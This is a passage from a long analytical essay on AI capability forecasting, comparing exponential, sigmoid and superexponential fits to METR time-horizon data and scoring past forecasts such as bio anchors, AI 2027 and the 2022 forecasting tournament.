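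They also found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Difficulty may have more flat or steep stretches above 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. If so, AI ability could improve at a constant rate while growth in the time horizon sped up or slowed down, and a trend fitted to horizons alone couldn't show why.

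### Is growth levelling off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 on the data used to fit it, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

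That comparison favours the sigmoid unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The total squared error in minutes depends mostly on the latest systems, whose horizons are longest. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at 10 minutes instead of 5 adds 25 to the total, while one that is 20% off for a three-hour system adds about 1,300. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues had too few systems to set any aside for testing.

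Later systems have provided such a test. A sigmoid is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the leading systems had horizons of about 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November and not among the 15 systems, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. The enlarged task suite accounts for some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

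The published curve therefore failed quickly, but its failure doesn't rule out a plateau. Anyone can refit a sigmoid with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, and Moss's saturating curve, fitted to more recent data, scored about as well as the others. METR says it doesn't use such curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

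Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as the older source was running out, and only another breakthrough of similar size can keep exponential growth going. They say that judging whether one will come requires expert knowledge of AI, because the curve can't be used to predict it.

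This model's forecasts don't diverge from those of METR's exponential until around July 2026. METR last added a system to its chart in May 2026, so the time horizon data can't yet be used to tell which model is more accurate.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each data set and measured their errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Like prequential scoring, and unlike leave-one-out scoring, the method never uses later results to predict earlier ones.

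Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematical ability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit each of these measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

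For each of the three measures, several accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of growth. It compared the curves by the size of their errors, which ranks their central forecasts but does not test their uncertainty estimates. The pair of lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because a forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have known that reasoning models would form a separate group worth fitting separately.

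The rival forecasts for the next few years differ mainly in how they continue the trend after this bend. Epoch AI's lines continue at the new, faster rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer increase spending on reasoning training so quickly. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau, and the AI Futures Project gives substantial weight to further acceleration.

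Evidence from inside AI companies is relevant to choosing between the trend models, but it is mixed. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but said this share was very uncertain. It also warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine most of the key evidence, because Anthropic had it removed as confidential.

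In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the publicly released systems alone fit constant progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased systems in METR's assessment made that explanation hard to maintain. So whether the data favoured a single jump or an acceleration depended on a few systems that outsiders couldn't see.

Naam reaches a less dramatic conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both findings could be true, since progress on tidy, automatically graded tasks may not carry over to messier work. If so, a model that accurately forecasts progress on tidy tasks could still be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

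### How much prior probability does superexponential growth deserve?

If the first doubling takes 4.3 months, which is Moss's estimate for the linear trend, and each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, three doublings take 11.9 months, compared with 12.9 months for an exponential. After a year of new data, the two curves are only about a month apart, far less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. But fifteen doublings take 38 months on the accelerating curve and 65 on the exponential.

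The AI Futures Project's timeline model has the same sensitivity. One of its parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and lower values mean superexponential growth. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising this parameter from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR (2026) cautioned that there is little data on the parameter.

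*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a collection of posts by an AI safety researcher, calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% probability on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Hilton thinks growth may well become superexponential once AI speeds up AI research, but that the existing measurements provide almost no information about when this will happen. The ordinary explanation for the recent speed-up is that developers were rapidly increasing the computation used for a new training method from a low base. That growth has to slow down when the method uses about as much computation as the rest of training.

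Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A system learning to do tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computation. If computation grows exponentially, the horizon should too. Hilton recommends an exponential forecast with wide error bars on its slope, using about one year of past data to forecast one year ahead and five years to forecast five.

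An AI Futures author replied that they agreed with most of what Hilton said about the data, which they thought hardly distinguished the two hypotheses. Their original forecast had weighted exponential and superexponential growth equally for conceptual reasons. They argued that going from one-hour projects to ten-hour ones requires planning and error correction, whereas someone who can keep making progress on a project for a million years needs hardly any new skills to continue for ten million. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* argues similarly, for shorter tasks, that AI that can do weeks of real work may need only slight changes to do years of it.

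A related argument is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Hilton objects that no complex system is perfectly reliable. An AI system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete 69 in a row only about half the time, so its horizon would be enormous but finite. The AI Futures author accepted this as the main argument against an infinite horizon, but found it strange that an AI system at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length.

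I think the conceptual case justifies a probability of more than 5% for superexponential growth at some point, but it is a much weaker guide to whether that growth has already begun. The argument about millions of years concerns time horizons far longer than any METR has measured.

Two later developments weaken Hilton's case. First, it assumed that AI did not yet speed up AI research enough to affect the chart, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. Second, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, much sooner than the researcher Noam Brown expected. Brown, whom Hilton quotes, had noticed that each year AI could solve problems that took people about ten times longer, from five seconds to a minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes. On that trend, he expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in perhaps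 2028. Hilton says that a careful study confirming superexponential growth in mathematics would be substantial evidence against the argument above, but that it would have to allow for selection, because people hear about the problems AI solves and not the ones it fails to solve.

### Do the data supply a Bayes factor of 19?

A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so someone who agrees with Hilton would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reach even odds. None of the comparisons above reports a Bayes factor between exponential and superexponential growth, but BIC can be used to estimate roughly how much better the accelerating curve would have to fit. With 24 AI systems, the BIC penalty for one extra parameter divides the odds by 4.9. The accelerating curve's best fit would therefore have to make the data about 93 times as likely as the exponential's best fit does. If the errors in the logarithm of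 the horizon are normal and independent, it would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by just under a third.

An accelerating curve might earn a large Bayes factor against a single exponential (a straight line on a log scale) fitted from 2019, because METR's doubling time is 196 days over the whole period and only 131 since 2023. But Hilton's preferred forecast and Epoch AI's two-line model already allow the slope to change. Against these models, the evidence for continuous acceleration is much weaker, and Epoch AI found that two lines predicted slightly better. A large Bayes factor over the single exponential would therefore mostly show that a single exponential describes the whole period poorly.

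An earlier AI Futures model included the option that growth is exponential up to some horizon and superexponential after that. If no system has reached the switching point, the existing data are equally likely under this option and under a plain exponential, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Those odds will stay the same however many more systems METR tests below that point.

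The weights used in the forecast are therefore almost the same as the prior weights on the two trends. Moss's intervals imply a 2.5% chance of a 125-year horizon before June 2031 under the linear trend and, if the uncertainty has a typical skewed shape, roughly a 90% chance under the quadratic trend. Someone who gives the quadratic trend 5% and the linear trend 95% should forecast a 7% chance, while someone who weights them equally should forecast 46%.

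### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the timeline model that came with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, focusing on the part that extrapolates time horizons. Titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual justification or empirical validation.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the future of AI is inherently more uncertain and less well understood than the things physicists model. It argues that the alternative to modelling is to rely on intuition alone, and that combining intuition with a model is better.

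This reply is reasonable, but the authors argued only that the model is better than the alternative. Titotal had asked whether its absolute accuracy is good enough to act on.

The mathematics of superexponential growth gives some support to titotal's demand for validation. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 12.5 times the length of the first, or about four and a half years if the first takes 4.3 months. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on the assumed acceleration and the length of the first doubling, but not on the current horizon, which is the best-measured quantity on METR's chart. A forecaster who thought today's systems could manage one second of work would get the same date as one who thought they could manage a day.

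Some validation was possible, because a model of this kind also forecasts horizons a few months ahead. Those forecasts can test its short-term accuracy, but they would do little to distinguish it from an exponential model that makes almost the same ones.

### Weights chosen by judgement

Forecasters who can't get decisive likelihoods have to choose weights in some other way. Examples include equal weights for exponential and superexponential growth, Hilton's 5%, and the weights that Epoch AI's staff gave to timeline models.

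The staff's weights of 0.50 for Cotra's model and 0.28 for Davidson's amount to odds of 1.8 to 1 in favor of Cotra's. With these as prior odds, Bayes' theorem would give 1.75 to 1 if transformative AI had not arrived by 2030 and 2.4 to 1 if it had. If it had still not arrived by 2050, the odds would be about 1.06 to 1, so on the two models' own probabilities, the staff would still slightly favor Cotra's model.

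## How well did past AI forecasts do, relatively and absolutely?

Since 2022, forecasters who expected fast AI progress have usually done better than those who expected slow progress, but on many questions both groups underestimated it. The published forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many forecasters gave a single date or told a story without stating probabilities, and their errors often had the same cause.

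### Biological anchors and Davidson's later model

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score Cotra's 2020 forecast against the true date. But the forecast depended on a few growth rates, which can now be checked. In 2025 John Crox compared such rates with data from Epoch AI to grade Davidson's 2023 model. That model, which is separate from Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, added to Cotra's approach the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Scott Alexander discusses the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and applies most of them to Cotra's model too.

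Cotra and Davidson were close to right about how fast companies would increase their spending on AI and how fast computation would get cheaper. They ignored the length of training runs, which mattered somewhat. Their big mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. They assumed about 30% a year, but it was about 200% according to Epoch AI's data. Over ten years, multiplying by 3 each year instead of 1.3 gives a result more than 4,000 times as large.

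According to the same data, effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, grows 10.7-fold a year. Suppose transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Developers would reach that level in about 12 years at the measured rate, or in about 18 if hardware grew as fast but algorithms improved by 30% a year.

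Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and AlexNet's task was an easy one. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched of the model's four main components. Alexander adds that several smaller errors also pushed the forecast later, which made the large error worse.

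Davidson's 2023 model looks better than Cotra's because its median of 2043, ten years earlier than hers, falls within the range of most current forecasts, which Alexander puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That advantage came from the model's term for self-improvement, which Alexander thinks had barely begun to have effects, and not from a better estimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's judgement that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late also relies on newer forecasts, which could be wrong. Cotra published probabilities for the date, so evaluators will eventually be able to score them.

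### How AI 2027's authors graded it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress up to a rapid takeoff in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as they had depicted. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

The 65% is an average of "pace of progress" multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is growing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that AI systems would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or 0.19 as a simple share. The scenario's revenue prediction of $18 billion a year was slightly too low, since OpenAI reached about $20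 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the kind of average. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of capability. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of average changed the result by more than the July update did.

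The multiplier also depends on what the forecasters believe about the starting point. AI's effect on the speed of AI software research scored only 17%. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of what the effect had been in early 2025. Suppose they originally thought that AI multiplied research speed by 1.3 and would reach 1.6, but now think it began at 1.05 and has reached 1.35. The gain is 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the old starting point it is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain.

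The result for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of *AI 2027*'s April 2025 model in which AI reached the coding milestone on the scenario's schedule. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve *AI 2027* originally published, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the authors put the overall pace at 70–90%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had removed old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench was one of the scenario's worst misses, so removing it probably raised the average.

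### Why the multiplier is not a proper score

The calculation doesn't use the forecaster's probabilities. Someone who was 99% sure of the scenario and someone who thought it had a 10% chance would get the same multiplier. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, so one quantity growing at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times that pace average to a perfect 1. Anyone can get a higher number from the same data by publishing a slower scenario. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the multiplier gives forecasters no reason to state what they believe.

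Lifland and Kokotajlo use the 65% ratio mainly to stretch the scenario's calendar. The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins about 21 months after publication and lasts until the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes that the same ratio applies to both the ordinary progress of 2025 and the takeoff, but grading the 2025 predictions tests only the ordinary progress. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a huge jump, and that the first doesn't imply the second.

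In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's authors chose what seemed most likely for the main points, then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. A wrong detail therefore doesn't count much against them. The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but found that the leading US companies were at most two months apart, rather than three to nine as in the scenario. By August they also thought that China had not concentrated its AI projects as depicted. Authors have a lot of freedom when they grade their own prose, and one reader of AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that "frequently" was left undefined in a prediction about how often companies would update their systems.

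Other scenarios have the same problem. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. It counts three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether having three on track and one wrong is better than expected. The scorecard does, however, state in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

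### What did the forecasting tournament find?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with very good records on earlier geopolitical questions. They did give probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Four were about AI benchmarks and mathematics:

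| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, the likelihood ratio in their favour is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. But the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

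Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give about 65 to 1, but this would be unfair to the superforecasters because the threshold for the three benchmarks is the score AI actually reached. The event therefore always happens, and someone who had expected absurdly fast progress would beat everybody.

An absolute test avoids this. If the percentages are the chances that the forecasters gave to progress at least this fast, they work like the transform values described earlier, and a calibrated forecaster's would average about 50%. The experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 4% chance of an average as low as the experts' and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of one as low as the superforecasters'. If all four depended on one thing, such as how fast language models would improve, those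 chances would be about 25% and 10%. How strongly the superforecasters' result counts against their calibration therefore depends on how independent the questions were.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

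Forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The experts overestimated this progress more than the superforecasters did. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of existential risk. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but a ranking on these questions gives little evidence of who is right about 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

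### Superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

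Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members on the first two questions below, but actual progress was far ahead of his forecasts on both.

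| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

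These are central forecasts, so they show the direction of the errors but not calibration. Todd also gave intervals, and three of the five contained the outcome. The other two were much too low. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but his forecast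 is weak evidence of skill because it was picked out afterwards from many public predictions.

Results from 2025 alone were more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey on what AI would achieve that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the typical respondent expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. Forecasts that the Planned Obsolescence blogger registered in the same survey in December 2024 were likewise somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Moving every AI forecast earlier in response to the later surprises would have made several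 of these forecasts worse.

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score. Todd suggests you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18. This rule of thumb is useful, but it allows promises to take up to three times as long as stated, and public promises rarely come with probabilities. The leaders also didn't answer the same questions as the panel, so their lead over it isn't a likelihood ratio.

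Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, defines the milestone precisely enough to test the prediction, and estimates about a 6% chance that the milestone will be reached in time. If it isn't, that forecast will have given about 94% to what happened. Nobody will be able to say how badly Anthropic did without knowing whether its own probability was, for example, 30% or 90%.

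### Did forecasters overestimate AI at work?

Most forecasters look too cautious when judged by benchmarks and revenue. In November 2026, Naam argued the opposite in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data from inside AI companies. On research tasks that staff gave to AI, it succeeded 80% of the time only when the tasks were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company reported because Naam corrected for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

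Using a general index of AI capability to extrapolate METR's measurements gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a project can finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whose work METR times, but this explains only part of the difference.

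Naam's figures count against anyone who treated a time horizon as the length of job that AI could take over in a company, but they don't refute the forecasts in Todd's comparison, which were about specified tests and revenue. As Naam acknowledges, *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark and real-world horizons could differ widely, but a warning without a probability can't be scored. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A single verdict on *AI 2027* would therefore be rather arbitrary, because it was too fast by one measure and too slow by another.

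### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published dates often enough to show how its authors' forecasts have changed. Its current model came out in December 2025. The table shows the two longest-serving authors' medians for Automated Coder, described earlier, and Superhuman AI Researcher. The latter is reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

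| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the new year, 2025–26 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

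In April the AI Futures Project attributed the change to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the usefulness of new coding systems. For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of forecasting Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same person chose the inputs to all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, and admit they may have been unconsciously biased.

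Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR's speed-up of 1.9 is a 90% increase, and four fifths of that is about 70%.) Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

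Posterior odds leave out this kind of absolute test. If METR's estimate is right, the August forecasts failed it fairly clearly, though a calibrated forecaster would still see a 4% event about once in 25 tries. All three authors used the same model, so their failures are not independent. The outcome is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would have put AI's contribution at about 1.24, a much less surprising result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. Outsiders can't settle the question because the most important evidence is redacted.

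The authors then kept the model's assumptions, discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is ordinary Bayesian conditioning, and it correctly ranks the histories that remain. But few histories remained, and all of them came from a model that had given METR's estimate very little probability. The authors also made simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and looked for faults in the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

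Large revisions don't by themselves show poor calibration, because a coherent forecaster's median can move and one series of revisions is weak evidence. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a much earlier median was still compatible with that forecast. Kokotajlo's interval was far narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's medians for AGI as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. If nothing happens, a median should move slightly later as time passes, because the earliest dates are ruled out. Five consecutive moves earlier suggest that progress kept exceeding Lifland's expectations. By November 2025, however, his median had moved back to 2035. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later,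 then moved much earlier during 2026. Before these reversals, a reader who expected either author's latest revision to continue would have been wrong about the next one.

Some newspapers reported the 2025 changes as if the authors had abandoned a firm prediction of 2027. The newspapers had compared the old modal year, the most likely one, with a new median. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 and Lifland's 2031. Since August 2026 the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, a late arrival of AGI won't count against the authors, and evaluators may be unable to score the forecasts.

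### One error counted many times

Most of the misses in Todd's comparison can be traced to forecasters' uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. This alone could explain why the FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizon forecasts all failed. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, but early progress looks more like repeated doubling, so going from 2% to 4% is comparable to going from 10% to 20%.

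Suppose forecaster G thinks there is a 10% chance of a fast trend, and forecaster H thinks there is a 20% chance. Both think each of ten AI milestones has a 90% chance of being reached if the trend is fast, and a 10% chance otherwise. G's forecast for each milestone is then 18%, and H's is 26%. The trend turns out to be fast, and AI reaches nine of the ten.

| | Treating the ten questions as independent | Allowing for the shared trend |
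|---|---|---|
| Chance of nine or more, according to G | 1 in 600,000 | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio favouring H over G | 25 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

G and H each made one forecast that turned out badly, H's slightly less so than G's. An evaluator who counts ten separate questions would instead conclude that G is hopelessly miscalibrated and that H is much better. Both gave the fast trend a low probability, but H would still have ranked above G if G had given it 40% and H 80%. Similarly, the tournament's experts clearly beat its superforecasters on the AI questions, but that ranking doesn't show that both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than 50%.

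Forecasters also learn from one another. When Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing, he partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project respects. The AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI jointly wrote the analysis of the 2025 survey. Sharing evidence should improve each forecast, but it also makes agreement between forecasters less informative. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3. Comparing these forecasters with one another would not have exposed the miss. Zvi thinks it was avoidable, because the companies had been reporting faster progress for months.

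### Can someone claim a record without recorded forecasts?

Comparisons of past predictions can easily go wrong even when the predictions were written down. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and concluded that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their own spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

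Armstrong accepted the correction and sorted the predictions again. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people outside AI and futurism. The groups did differ, but these figures don't show which was more accurate.

In May 2022, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for claiming to forecast better than others without a record that anyone could check. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for abruptly moving their AI forecasts earlier after Google DeepMind released Gato, a system that could play games and hold conversations. Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also expected to beat Metaculus on questions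 about AGI, but agreed that most of these hadn't resolved and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus in the meantime.

One of the mocked forecasters, David Johnston, explained the change differently. The Metaculus question required one system to do several unrelated things, and Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The apparent failure to foresee AI progress was partly uncertainty about the question's wording, which nobody could have learned from the dates alone.

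The retrospective evidence is limited but still useful. The commenter Zack M. Davis pointed out that in a well-known debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved this wrong. But Davis also warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record. Kokotajlo's own 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is stronger evidence because it was published in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. However, the scenario gave no probabilities for individual events, and Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda proved less effective than it predicted.

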